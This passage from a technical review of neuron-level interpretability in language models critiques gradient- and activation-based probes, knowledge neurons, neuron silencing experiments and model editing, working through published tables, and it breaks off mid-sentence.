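Magn-Probe compares each neuron's NeurGrad across the candidates. Some neurons tend to have their highest NeurGrad for the correct answer, and others tend to have their lowest. The probe records each neuron's tendency and ranks neurons by how consistently they follow it. Each selected neuron then votes for the candidate with its highest or lowest value, depending on its tendency. For both voting probes, the validation questions determine how many neurons vote, from 1 to 8,192 in powers of two.

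Tree-Probe can use combinations of neurons instead of treating each neuron's contribution as independent. For each neuron, it records which candidate has the largest NeurGrad. These records are the input to a random forest of 100 decision trees, which vote on the answer. A tree can learn rules such as "if neuron 12's largest NeurGrad is for candidate a and neuron 80's is for candidate b, answer b".

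Consider how Magn-Probe would handle the item about the alarm set for "10:00 PM", where a is presumably correct. Suppose it uses five neurons with these invented values:

| Neuron | Usual value for the correct answer | NeurGrad for "a" | NeurGrad for "b" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest | +0.004 | −0.004 | a |
| 2 | Lowest | −0.002 | +0.002 | a |
| 3 | Highest | −0.009 | +0.009 | b |
| 4 | Lowest | −0.001 | +0.001 | a |
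| 5 | Lowest | +0.003 | −0.003 | b |

The probe answers "a" by three votes to two. Neuron 3 has by far the largest effect on the answer, but its vote counts no more than the others'. A neuron that always favoured "a" would be useless, because "a" is correct on only half of the questions. To rank highly, a neuron has to change which letter it favours depending on which sentence is acceptable.

### Results on the linguistic tasks

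Zhao and colleagues ran all 22 tasks on Llama2-7B, once with instructions only (zero-shot) and once with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). The model's own answer is the candidate to which it assigns the highest probability. Accuracy on the linguistic tasks was as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Chance | Setting | Model's own answer | Polar-Probe | Magn-Probe | Tree-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
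| Error detection | 50 | Zero-shot | 50.0 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
| | | Few-shot | 50.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Part of speech | 25 | Zero-shot | 50.5 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| | | Few-shot | 57.3 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Phrase type | 25 | Zero-shot | 35.1 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 100.0 |
| | | Few-shot | 27.1 | 28.2 | 39.1 | 100.0 |
| Named entities | 25 | Zero-shot | 39.5 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 100.0 |
| | | Few-shot | 36.1 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 100.0 |

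Magn-Probe beat the model in all eight rows. The improvement was about 30 percentage points on error detection and 4 to 14 points on the other tasks, including under 5 points on parts of speech. The best voting probe chose the right tag out of four 62% of the time, while the linear probe on BERT's activations described in the previous section tagged 96% of words correctly with a much larger set of tags. The linear probe used the states for the word itself and learned a separate weight for every dimension and tag, so the comparison favors it. The gap still suggests that the MCEval8K scores depend heavily on whether the model can follow the question, and are a poor measure of how much it encodes about parts of speech.

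Zhao and colleagues also examined how many neurons a skill needs. Most tasks reached their best score with at most 256, while tasks about facts and common sense needed more. They conclude that handling facts takes a more diverse set of neurons. However, this pattern holds only when the prompt includes worked examples. With instructions only, Magn-Probe did best with 4 neurons on both fact-recall tasks (one English, one multilingual) and 16 on commonsense questions, but 1,024 on error detection. Adding examples raised the best number for commonsense questions to 8,192. Scores probably vary so little near their peaks that the exact optimum means little.

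The useful neurons were also easy to replace. Zhao and colleagues ranked all 352,256 neurons from most to least consistent, divided them into groups of 64, and built a separate Magn-Probe from each group. Accuracy declined only gradually, and even the last groups did better than guessing. This could mean that the model spreads each skill over most of its neurons. But with more than two options, the softmax factor alone would let neurons unrelated to the task reveal the model's preferred option.

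### Gradients against activations

Only the final version of the paper compares gradients with activations. It covers six tasks, one from each genre, with worked examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues identify the activation method as the one from Wang and colleagues (2022), which predicts a label from whether a neuron is above or below its average. The following table gives the accuracy of the activation probe and then that of Magn-Probe, for the four models that have both scores:

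| Task | Llama3.2-3B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 63.3 / 61.8 | 45.3 / 49.8 | 87.7 / 87.7 | 82.6 / 83.3 |
| News topics | 85.7 / 77.6 | 84.9 / 70.2 | 85.8 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 81.2 |
| Paraphrases | 84.3 / 83.1 | 82.5 / 81.5 | 88.9 / 87.3 | 86.0 / 85.4 |
| Common sense | 68.1 / 69.1 | 61.3 / 63.9 | 81.6 / 81.4 | 73.3 / 74.0 |
| Hallucinations | 82.2 / 78.0 | 78.8 / 78.3 | 82.1 / 77.3 | 80.7 / 79.8 |
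| Facts, five languages | 56.3 / 57.0 | 62.2 / 63.7 | 79.5 / 78.5 | 78.1 / 78.5 |

Activations did better in 15 of the 24 comparisons and gradients in 8, with one tie. Six of the eight wins for gradients were on commonsense and factual questions, and the other two were on named entities, the only linguistic task in the comparison.

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. With 1,000 test questions, a score of about 73% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Both probes were presumably tested on the same questions, which makes the gap between them somewhat more precise than if the scores were independent, but a one-point difference could still easily be chance. Only seven gaps exceed three points, and activations scored higher in six of them. The exception is named entities in Llama2-7B, where gradients scored 4.5 points higher. On named entities, gradients also scored 0.7 points higher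 in Llama3.1-8B, but they tied with activations in Qwen2.5-7B and scored 1.5 points lower in Llama3.2-3B, so the advantage is not consistent across models.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models master simple linguistic knowledge early, so it "becomes saturated during pretraining", while complex knowledge remains undertrained and gradients capture it better. One pattern in the table fits this explanation. On both commonsense and factual questions, the gradient probe did worst relative to the activation probe in Qwen2.5-7B, which was also the most accurate model on those questions and so had presumably learned that knowledge best. But the differences are about the size of the standard error, and there are only four models.

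The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. The explanation predicts that activations will win on linguistic tasks, but gradients were ahead by 0.9 points on average on named entities. Activations clearly won only on news topics and hallucination detection, which the benchmark does not classify as linguistic. It is also unclear how saturation would work. A confident model has smaller gradients, but the voting probe uses only their order, which stays the same when they shrink unless rounding erases the differences.

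The paper's other argument is that activations work poorly with more than two labels. This fits the results on the paraphrase and hallucination tasks, which have two options and on which activations beat gradients in all eight comparisons. Gradients beat activations only on tasks with four or five options, but activations did better by 7 to 15 points on news topics, which also have four options.

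The format of the answers could explain both results. In the news task, the letters always stand for the same topics, with b for sports and c for business, so a neuron that responds to words about sport helps predict the letter b. In the commonsense and factual tasks, the letters stand for different things in every question, so an activation is useful only if it reflects where the right option appears in the list. A gradient probe gets a separate value for each letter in both kinds of task. If this explanation is right, shuffling the letters in the news task should remove much of the activation probe's lead. Until someone tries that, we can't tell whether the results differ because of the type of knowledge or the format of the question.

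The activation probe may also have been at a disadvantage throughout, because it works best with tuned prompts and Zhao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

### Four problems with the probes

The following four objections are original and rest on the published tables and formulas, so new experiments could overturn them.

The most basic problem is that NeurGrad isn't a pure gradient, because it includes the sign of the activation. Take a neuron in the last layer whose output vector points towards "a" and away from "b". Ignoring normalisation, its plain gradient for "a" is positive on every question, so it doesn't indicate which sentence is acceptable. Suppose the neuron's activation is positive when the first sentence is acceptable and negative when the second is. Its NeurGrad for "a" is then positive when "a" is the correct answer and negative when "b" is. In this example, the activation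 supplies all of the information about the question, even though the probe's input is nominally a gradient.

This matters especially for the comparison with activations. In Llama2-7B, activations average about zero over all neurons. If a neuron's average is also near zero, the sign of its activation is almost the same as the feature in the activation probe, which is whether the neuron is above or below average. The two probes may therefore share much of their information. One could test this by running the same vote with the plain gradient, the sign of the activation, and the product of the two.

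The disputed sign in the NeurGrad formula, by contrast, makes no difference to the voting probes. Multiplying every value by −1 turns each neuron's highest value into its lowest, so training records the opposite tendency. Zhao and colleagues gave the formula with a minus sign in the first version of the paper, and the Magn-Probe scores for Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B on the six comparison tasks are identical in that version and the final one.

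The second problem concerns tasks with two answers. When those answers hold nearly all the probability, the softmax formula makes their gradients opposite for any neuron. Zhao and colleagues offer the opposite gradients for "yes" and "no" on the paraphrase task (a correlation of −0.9996) as a reason why simple voting works so well, but a neuron unrelated to paraphrase would show the same pattern. The 3% of neurons without opposite signs probably have gradients so small that rounding or other tokens determine the sign.

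As a result, a neuron supplies one independent value for a two-option question and not two, which removes the advantage that gradients are supposed to have over activations. It also makes Polar-Probe and Magn-Probe nearly equivalent. If the gradients for "a" and "b" are exact opposites, "positive for the correct answer" means the same as "highest for the correct answer". The few-shot results for the six tasks with two options bear this out:

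| Task | Model's own answer | Polar-Probe | Magn-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 50.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Hallucinations | 52.0 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Paraphrases | 52.4 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Fact-checking | 67.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Toxicity | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Film reviews | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.9 |

The two probes differ by at most 0.3 points here, or three questions out of 1,000, but by 10 points or more on several tasks with more options.

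The same table illustrates the third problem, which is that a probe can beat the model just by correcting its bias towards one answer. The probe's improvement shrinks as the model's own accuracy rises, from about 33 points on error detection to nothing on film reviews. Part of this is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time leaves little room for improvement. But the zero-shot score on error detection was exactly 50.0%, which is what a model would get by answering "a" (or "b") to every question. Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B also scored exactly 50.0% on paraphrases, even with worked examples.

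As with the model that always answers "yes" in the earlier example, the size of such a model's margin may still indicate which answer is correct. If its average margins when a is correct and when b is correct were 1.7 standard deviations apart, the best threshold on the margin would pick the correct answer about 80% of the time. This threshold would be about as accurate as Magn-Probe with zero-shot prompts, and it wouldn't use any information about neurons.

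The result on the stereotype task is even stranger. Llama2-7B chose the right option out of three only 11% of the time, far below chance, while Polar-Probe reached 83% with zero-shot prompts. The model must distinguish between the options to be wrong so reliably. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how badly the model's top choice matches the labels more than where the model stores its knowledge of stereotypes.

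In the first version, Zhao and colleagues take the narrower gap between probe and model in Llama2-70B as a sign that large models are good at recalling their knowledge. On paraphrases, for example, the probe's lead fell from 29 points in the 7B model to 7 points in the 70B model. But the gap would also narrow if the larger model were less biased towards one answer. A classifier trained only on the option logits would help distinguish these explanations.

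Finally, Tree-Probe scored 100.0% with zero-shot prompts on eight tasks, including three of the four linguistic ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why. To have even a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake, a classifier needs a true accuracy of about 99.7%. That seems out of reach for one of the eight tasks, predicting the exact number of stars in an Amazon review, because two customers can write almost the same review and one give four stars and the other five. On the part-of-speech task, Tree-Probe reached only 58.5%.

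Several things could produce such scores. The test questions might overlap with the training questions, or the table might mistakenly report accuracy on the training set, which a random forest with unlimited depth can fit almost perfectly. The features might reveal the label through the way the code orders the candidates. The datasets might also contain patterns that predict the answer, such as consistent formatting differences between corrected and uncorrected sentences. The published results don't show whether any of these happened, and no single one obviously explains why the English fact-recall task fell from 100.0% to 74.6% when the prompt included worked examples, while multilingual part-of-speech tagging rose from 77.4% to 100.0%.

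The claim that skills depend on interactions between neurons rests largely on Tree-Probe's results. Tree-Probe averaged 82% over all 22 zero-shot tasks, compared with 59% for Magn-Probe. On the 14 tasks without perfect scores, the averages are 71% and 59%, so the advantage falls from 23 points to 12. Those 12 points may reflect interactions, but they could also arise because a random forest can weight neurons unequally, which the voting probes can't do.

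Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that linguistic tasks need deeper trees than factual ones may have the same weakness. When they varied the depth, the best was 64 for parts of speech, 128 for error detection and 256 for the other two linguistic tasks, compared with 4 for common sense. But all eight tasks with perfect few-shot scores did best at a depth of 128 or more, and only two other tasks did. One of the eight is a factual task about dates, which did best with the deepest trees, at 1,024. Deep trees are good at memorising individual examples, so whatever produced the perfect scores may also have made deep trees work best.

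### New prompts and new answer words

If a neuron's gradient represents a skill, it should keep its predictive value when the researcher asks the question differently. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the paraphrase task with 12 prompts, which varied in their instructions, their worked examples and their answer words. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no", and others for "a" or "b". They built a classifier from 32 neurons on one prompt X, applied it to another prompt Y, and calculated

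$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\max(A_{X\to Y} - 0.5,\;0)}{\max(A_{Y\to Y} - 0.5,\;0)},$$

where $A_{X\to Y}$ is the accuracy on Y of the classifier built on X, and 0.5 is the accuracy of guessing. If a classifier built on Y itself is right 82% of the time and one from another prompt is right 66% of the time, robustness is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Robustness stayed close to 1 when only the instructions or examples changed, but fell sharply when the answer words changed. The neurons therefore aren't specific to one wording of the question, which is good evidence against the simplest kind of memorising. Their gradients do depend on the answer tokens, though. A neuron's slope for "yes" reflects how its output affects the logit of "yes", which may differ from its effect on the logit of "b".

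The robustness measure can't show whether the neurons lost their information or changed direction. If the neurons from the yes/no prompt were wrong on 80% of the a/b questions, they would still carry plenty of information, since reversing every vote would give 80% accuracy. But because the formula replaces anything below chance with zero, they would get the same robustness score as neurons that carry no information about paraphrase. Keeping the same neurons and relearning their tendencies on the new prompt would distinguish the two cases.

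In every a/b prompt that Zhao and colleagues print, "a" means that the sentences are not paraphrases and "b" means that they are. Robustness across these prompts therefore doesn't rule out neurons that link paraphrase to the letter "b" specifically. Swapping the options would test that. The robustness test covered only paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether gradients for agreement would transfer. An equivalent test for agreement would select neurons on "is" and "are" and test them on "was" and "were".

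Activations may depend less on the answer words, since Wang and colleagues found that random label words barely changed the ranking of skill neurons. However, they tuned a new prompt for each set of labels, while Zhao and colleagues reused the whole classifier, which is a harder test.

### Other work with gradients

Song, He and colleagues used gradients to find neurons for general tasks before Zhao and colleagues did, with a method called Causal Gradient Variation with Special Tokens (*Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, 2024). *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes the method as examining how gradients vary at a few special tokens, such as those in the prompt or the separators between its parts, on the assumption that information about the task concentrates there. Zhao and colleagues class this work with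 studies of activations, which understates how close it is to their own, although Song and colleagues used gradients only to select neurons and then changed those neurons' activations. Leng and Xiong, in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, also selected neurons for particular tasks by gradient attribution and checked them by deactivating them.

*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* also summarises Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution, a method that gives less weight to neurons that come up for many different questions and removes those associated with generic tokens such as option letters. Applying the same filter to the skill neurons found with MCEval8K would show how many are specific to the skill and how many just help to produce an "a" or a "b".

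No independent replication of the MCEval8K probes seems to have appeared by October 2026, but two studies from that year test gradients as a source of information in other ways. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether a model can answer a question correctly, without needing a list of answers. Before the model generates anything, the method computes the gradient of the next-token distribution's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. For each layer, it then compares the number of dimensions that the gradient effectively occupies with the number that the activations occupy. A small classifier uses the resulting ratios to make the prediction.

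In tests on three models and six datasets of questions and mathematics problems, this version gave the best result in 19 of 36 settings, ahead of methods based on hidden states and on the model's stated confidence. Wang, Liang and colleagues argue that hidden states also record irrelevant features of the input, such as its length. On a sample of questions that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't answer, input length correlated at 0.59 with the effective dimension of the hidden states and at 0.18 with the ratio.

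Their gradients are with respect to weights, however, which changes what the result shows. The gradient for the matrix that holds a feed-forward block's output vectors is

$$g = \sum_t \Delta_t\, h_t^\top,$$

where $h_t$ contains the neurons' activations at position $t$ and $\Delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output there. Activations are one of the two factors in every term. The success of *GRADE* therefore shows that the combination is informative, and doesn't favour gradients over activations. The method also predicts only whether the model will be right, and the tests didn't include grammar.

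*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) is the closest related work. It compares activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights on 15 tasks and ten models. Two of the tasks are grammatical: telling singular from plural pronouns, and telling first, second and third person apart. The study looks for a single direction that spans many activations or weights, rather than studying individual neurons.

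In the simpler of the two methods, the researcher takes a sentence with a missing word and computes the chosen signal, such as activations or gradients, for two candidates, such as "she" and "he". Subtracting one signal from the other and averaging over many sentences gives a direction for the concept that distinguishes the candidates. To detect the concept in a new case, the researcher measures how closely the new signal aligns with that direction. Across models and tasks, activations detected concepts best, while gradients were better for changing the model's behaviour. In the six-task comparison, activation probes were also slightly better overall at identifying the right answer.

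Part of the advantage of activations in detection may come from having the answer in the text. Before the missing word, the activations are the same for "she" and "he", so Drechsel and Herbold insert the candidate before recording them. A gradient can be taken at the earlier position because the candidate enters through the loss. If their detection test supplies the words in the same way, an activation score mainly reflects how well the model distinguishes two words already in its input, which should be easy. Their results for sparse autoencoders, which learn large dictionaries of directions from activations, also suggest this. For most models, detection got worse when they selected features from the position before the word. A test of whether the model can infer the right pronoun from context would need to record both signals before the pronoun appears.

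## Silencing and boosting the neurons each method selects

A probe can find the right answer in neurons that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses them, researchers change the neurons during a run and measure the effect on the output. They usually either silence the neurons, by setting their activations to zero, or boost them, by doubling their activations. The gradient-based studies below all rank neurons by an attribution score rather than by the plain gradient. Such a score suits both treatments because silencing and doubling change an activation by the same amount in opposite directions. Neither treatment changes a neuron whose activation is zero, however large its gradient. These experiments therefore test the product of activation and gradient, and give little evidence about gradients alone.

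### Knowledge neurons

Dai and others began this line of work with *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), which looked for the neurons in BERT responsible for single facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They wrote each fact as several differently worded fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each prompt, they computed integrated gradients of the correct word's probability, with a baseline of zero, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts. This should remove neurons that respond to only one phrasing and leave those connected with the fact. Silencing the remaining neurons made the correct answer less likely and left most other words largely unaffected. They concluded that feed-forward neurons store facts, a view now known as the knowledge neuron thesis.

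Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reuse the search in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* and give its settings. A neuron counts for a prompt if its attribution is at least 20% of the highest one. The search starts with neurons that count for at least 70% of the prompts, then raises or lowers that threshold by five percentage points at a time until two to five neurons remain. Because the search is set to return so few neurons, their small number can't be evidence that a fact occupies only a few neurons.

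### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar, using minimal pairs from BLiMP. Their main example is determiner-noun agreement, as in "Carl cures those horses" against "Carl cures that horses". BERT has to fill in the determiner. They inserted each of 283 determiner-noun combinations into 1,000 sentences, and these sentences served the same purpose as the different wordings of a fact.

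Two neurons were selected especially often. A plural neuron in layer 9 (layers are numbered 0 to 11) was selected for every combination with "these" or "those". A singular neuron in layer 10 was selected for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that", although the paper's appendix lists 88% and 81%. Neither was selected for the opposite grammatical number.

Niu and colleagues then silenced each neuron and measured how the probabilities of various words before the noun changed. They divided each change by the smaller of the old and new probabilities, so a halved probability scores −1 and a doubled one scores +1. Silencing the plural neuron made every plural word less likely and most singular words more likely, with little effect on words that go with either number. The effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "two", "several" and "every". Silencing the singular neuron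 had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. This is fairly direct evidence that an attribution can lead to a neuron with a grammatical role.

But BERT still chose the right determiner nearly every time:

| Sentences | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Adjective before the noun | 97.1 | 94.4 |
| Adjective before an irregular noun | 97.4 | 95.4 |

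Niu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for doubting that the neurons contain knowledge. They think information is concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model determines the final output.

The other reason is that silencing the plural neuron made the word "scattered" significantly less likely. English allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed a similar but smaller bias. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together, not only which combinations the grammar permits. Niu and colleagues therefore say that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

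The first reason is weaker than the second. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.60 and "that" 0.01. If silencing a neuron halves the first and doubles the second, "those" is still far more probable, at 0.30 against 0.02. To reverse the order, silencing the neuron would have to change the ratio by a factor of more than 60. An accuracy of 100% suggests that BERT usually gave the correct word a much higher probability than the wrong one, and BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so a loss of five points from silencing one or two of them is considerable. The accuracy that remains does count against the claim that these neurons hold the rule by themselves, but they could still be part of a mechanism spread over many neurons.

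The search has a further problem that the paper doesn't discuss. It uses the probability of the correct determiner, which is a plural word exactly when the noun is plural. A neuron that fires equally strongly in every sentence and always pushes towards "these" and "those" would therefore get a high attribution when the correct answer is plural and a negative one when it is singular. The search would identify it as a perfect plural neuron, even though it carries no information about the noun. Silencing it wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that would also make plural words less likely and singular words more likely. The attribution can't rule this out, but comparing the neuron's activation in "Carl cures ___ horse" and "Carl cures ___ horses" would.

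The results also depend on which word is missing. When BERT has to fill in the noun instead, the search returns more than 20 neurons for each grammatical number, and the original two don't seem to be among them. The test has four determiners but hundreds of nouns, so the noun search has to cover many more output words. If the neurons held the agreement rule itself, at least some of them should appear in both searches.

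Niu and colleagues found the neurons for grammar and for facts equally easy to locate. To narrow the search to a handful of neurons, they required each neuron to recur in 62% to 78% of prompts for six determiner tests and in 51% to 81% for six kinds of fact. Both kinds of neuron were in the top layers, and Niu and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle grammar and facts. The search method could also produce this similarity, because it selects neurons that influence an output word, and neurons in the top layers do so most directly.

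### Locating knowledge and editing it

If a few neurons stored a fact, changing them should change the model's answer. Niu and colleagues cite tests on two collections of facts in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

ROME does much better by this measure. It slightly changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer for a given subject. Niu and colleagues report success rates above 96% for ROME in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but they found that the edits often didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, its completions directed people with a toothache to a lawyer but people with tooth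 pain to a dentist.

They tried the same with agreement, editing GPT-2 XL so that "The authors near the taxi drivers" was followed by "is". The edit spread to "The authors near the dancers", but "The pilots near the dancers" was still followed by "are", so the edit didn't alter a general rule. The model may still have such a rule, because ROME writes a new association for one particular subject and an edit to "authors" wouldn't be expected to affect "pilots".

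ROME's designers chose where to edit by causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject's tokens, restore one internal state at a time, and see which one brings back the right answer. As Niu and colleagues recount, Hase and others (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the results of tracing didn't match the effects of editing, and concluded that understanding a mechanism may not always help in changing it. Niu and colleagues reject that conclusion and blame the narrow focus on feed-forward weights. On either view, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model normally keeps its knowledge, because an edit can override a process without changing the place where it normally happens.

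### Neurons for parts of speech and cultures

More recent studies select thousands of neurons and compare them with randomly chosen ones. In the study most closely related to grammar, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences and looked for neurons that help it produce a noun, verb, adjective or adverb next. To make sure each sentence called for only one part of speech, they had another model complete it ten times and kept it only if all ten completions and the original text agreed.

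For each sentence they computed integrated gradients and took the top 5% of neurons in every layer. They then kept the 100 neurons in each layer that came up most often for each part of speech, and dropped those that came up about equally for all four. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Silencing them often changed the part of speech of the next word:

| Next word | Selected neurons silenced (%) | Random neurons silenced (%) |
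|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37.0 | 0.85 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |

The averages are 41.2% for the selected neurons and 3.6% for an equal number of random ones, so the model depends far more on the selected neurons. But random neurons are a weak control because their attributions are mostly tiny. Silencing any 5,228 highly influential neurons might disrupt the next word enough to change its part of speech. A better control would be to silence the 1,395 neurons that also had high attributions but that the study's part-of-speech filter removed. This would show whether a preference for one part of speech makes any difference. The paper also describes silencing the selected neurons together, so the table doesn't show whether "verb neurons" matter more for verbs than for nouns.

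Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next word's part of speech from which of the selected neurons had high attributions. In the last layer, it was right 91% of the time using 97 neurons. Its input consists of integrated gradients for the word that the model predicts, although they describe it as activation patterns. These gradients already depend on whether the target is, for example, "run" or "table", so the classifier may be recognising the target word. Their conclusion that grammatical neurons lie in all layers has a similar weakness, because the method selects neurons from every layer.

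Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, took more care to exclude irrelevant neurons. They study everyday cultural knowledge, such as what children in different countries eat as a snack, but the design would work for grammar. They multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient for the right answer and take the highest value at any position in the text. They then subtract the neuron's score on a version of the question that keeps only the answer options and the instructions. They also discard neurons that score highly on simple reading exercises about country names. These steps are meant to remove neurons that deal with the answer format or respond to country names such as "Mexico".

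To combine the questions, they weight each neuron's score by the probability $p$ of the right answer, on the grounds that confident answers are more reliable. The weighting doesn't quite do that. For a one-token answer, the gradient of the probability already contains a factor of $p(1-p)$, so each question counts in proportion to

$$p \times p(1-p) = p^2(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$. A question that the model answers with 99% confidence counts about one fifteenth as much as one that it answers with 67% confidence. The method therefore favours neurons that matter for moderately difficult questions.

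The final selection was less than 1% of all neurons, including some in attention blocks. Yamamoto and colleagues used questions about food, work and sport to select the neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. The table shows percentage accuracy for the intact model, with the culture neurons silenced, and with the same number of random neurons silenced (averaged over ten draws). Guessing gives 25% on culture and 20% on common sense.

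| Model | Culture | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 / 40.0 / 62.2 | 80.9 / 79.3 / 78.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 / 35.8 / 65.5 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 / 35.1 / 63.3 | 80.4 / 70.6 / 78.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 / 35.5 / 57.6 | 79.7 / 71.9 / 78.9 |

The selected neurons also mattered for topics that the selection hadn't covered and when the models had to write short answers in other languages. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on the short-answer questions fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% for random neurons. Neurons that merely promote one option letter therefore can't fully explain the effect. The selected neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers, whereas Niu and colleagues found top-layer neurons in BERT, but the models and methods are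 too different to say why.

### Selecting neurons by how often they fire

Activation-based selection has had its main success with languages. Tang and others (2024) introduced a method called Language Activation Probability Entropy, or LAPE, in *Language-Specific Neurons*. For each neuron, it estimates the probability $p_l$ that the neuron is active on a token of language $l$, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_l q_l \log q_l, \qquad q_l = \frac{p_l}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

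Low entropy means that a neuron fires mainly in one or a few languages. For example, among six languages, a neuron that is active on 30% of Russian tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of about 0.64, while one that is equally active in all six has an entropy of 1.79. The calculation doesn't require a target token or a right answer.

Yamamoto and colleagues object that methods of this kind count only positive activations and treat negative ones as inactivity, although both carry information. Suppose a gated neuron's activation is −4 throughout Russian text and −0.1 elsewhere. The neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector in Russian text, but its activation frequency is zero in every language, so the method does not select it. Attribution would detect the neuron as long as it affected the answer.

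How serious this objection is depends on where one measures the activation. In a gated neuron, the product of the two factors can be strongly negative. The gate alone, after the Swish function, never falls below about −0.28, so a method that counts positive gate values loses little by ignoring the negative ones. It would still miss how the other factor changes the neuron's contribution, including its sign. The objection applies only to counting positive activations, since an average or a linear probe uses negative values too.

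They also object that culture, unlike language, doesn't show up in every token. A neuron that fires on three culturally specific words in a 300-word text has a frequency of only 1%. This seems relevant to grammar too, since whether a subject is singular or plural matters at only a few positions in a sentence.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested LAPE on Gemma 3 12B, along with a later method that looks for culture neurons by the same principle and then excludes the language neurons. Silencing the LAPE neurons for a language made the model worse at predicting text, most of all in that language, so activation frequency finds neurons that the model depends on. However, silencing the neurons from either method hardly changed the model's accuracy on questions about culture.

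This isn't a fair comparison of activations and gradients. LAPE selects neurons for languages, so a weak result here isn't a failure at its own task. The questions were all in English, so neurons that help with Danish or Persian had little chance to affect the results. The groups also differed greatly in size. The later method found only 60 neurons for Danish culture and 2,462 for Chinese, while the gradient method selected between 2,101 and 3,041 for each of eight countries.

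### Equal numbers of neurons

Two studies compare selection methods more directly. In the first, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter for a particular question, using multiple-choice questions on school subjects and on facts in six languages. Their method, mentioned in the previous section, starts with integrated gradients and multiplies each neuron's score by

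$$\log\frac{|C|}{n+1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number of questions for which the neuron scores highly. With 100 questions, a neuron that comes up for nine of them has its score multiplied by 2.3, and one that comes up for 99 has its score multiplied by zero. Finally, they remove neurons that express common words or option letters. This leaves about 13 to 15 neurons per question.

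The evaluation boosted or suppressed the selected neurons and compared how much the right answer's probability changed on the question they were selected for and on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 between the two changes means the neurons affect both equally.

| Selection | Subjects: boost | Subjects: suppress | Languages: boost | Languages: suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
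| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Full method, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

The full method did much better than selecting the neurons with the highest activations. But a ratio doesn't show how large the effects were, since changes of 40% and 1% give the same ratio as changes of 0.4% and 0.01%. The last two rows may be the most informative comparison. Removing the common neurons roughly quadrupled the ratios for languages, so many of the neurons the attributions first selected were related to the answer's form. The skill neurons that Zhao and colleagues found with gradients also come from multiple-choice questions, so they probably include such neurons too.

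Chen and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the linear factor of each gated neuron because it gave better results than the gate, and Saki Norouzi and colleagues followed them. In theory the choice shouldn't matter. If $a = su$, where $s$ is the gate after its nonlinear function and $u$ is the linear factor, then

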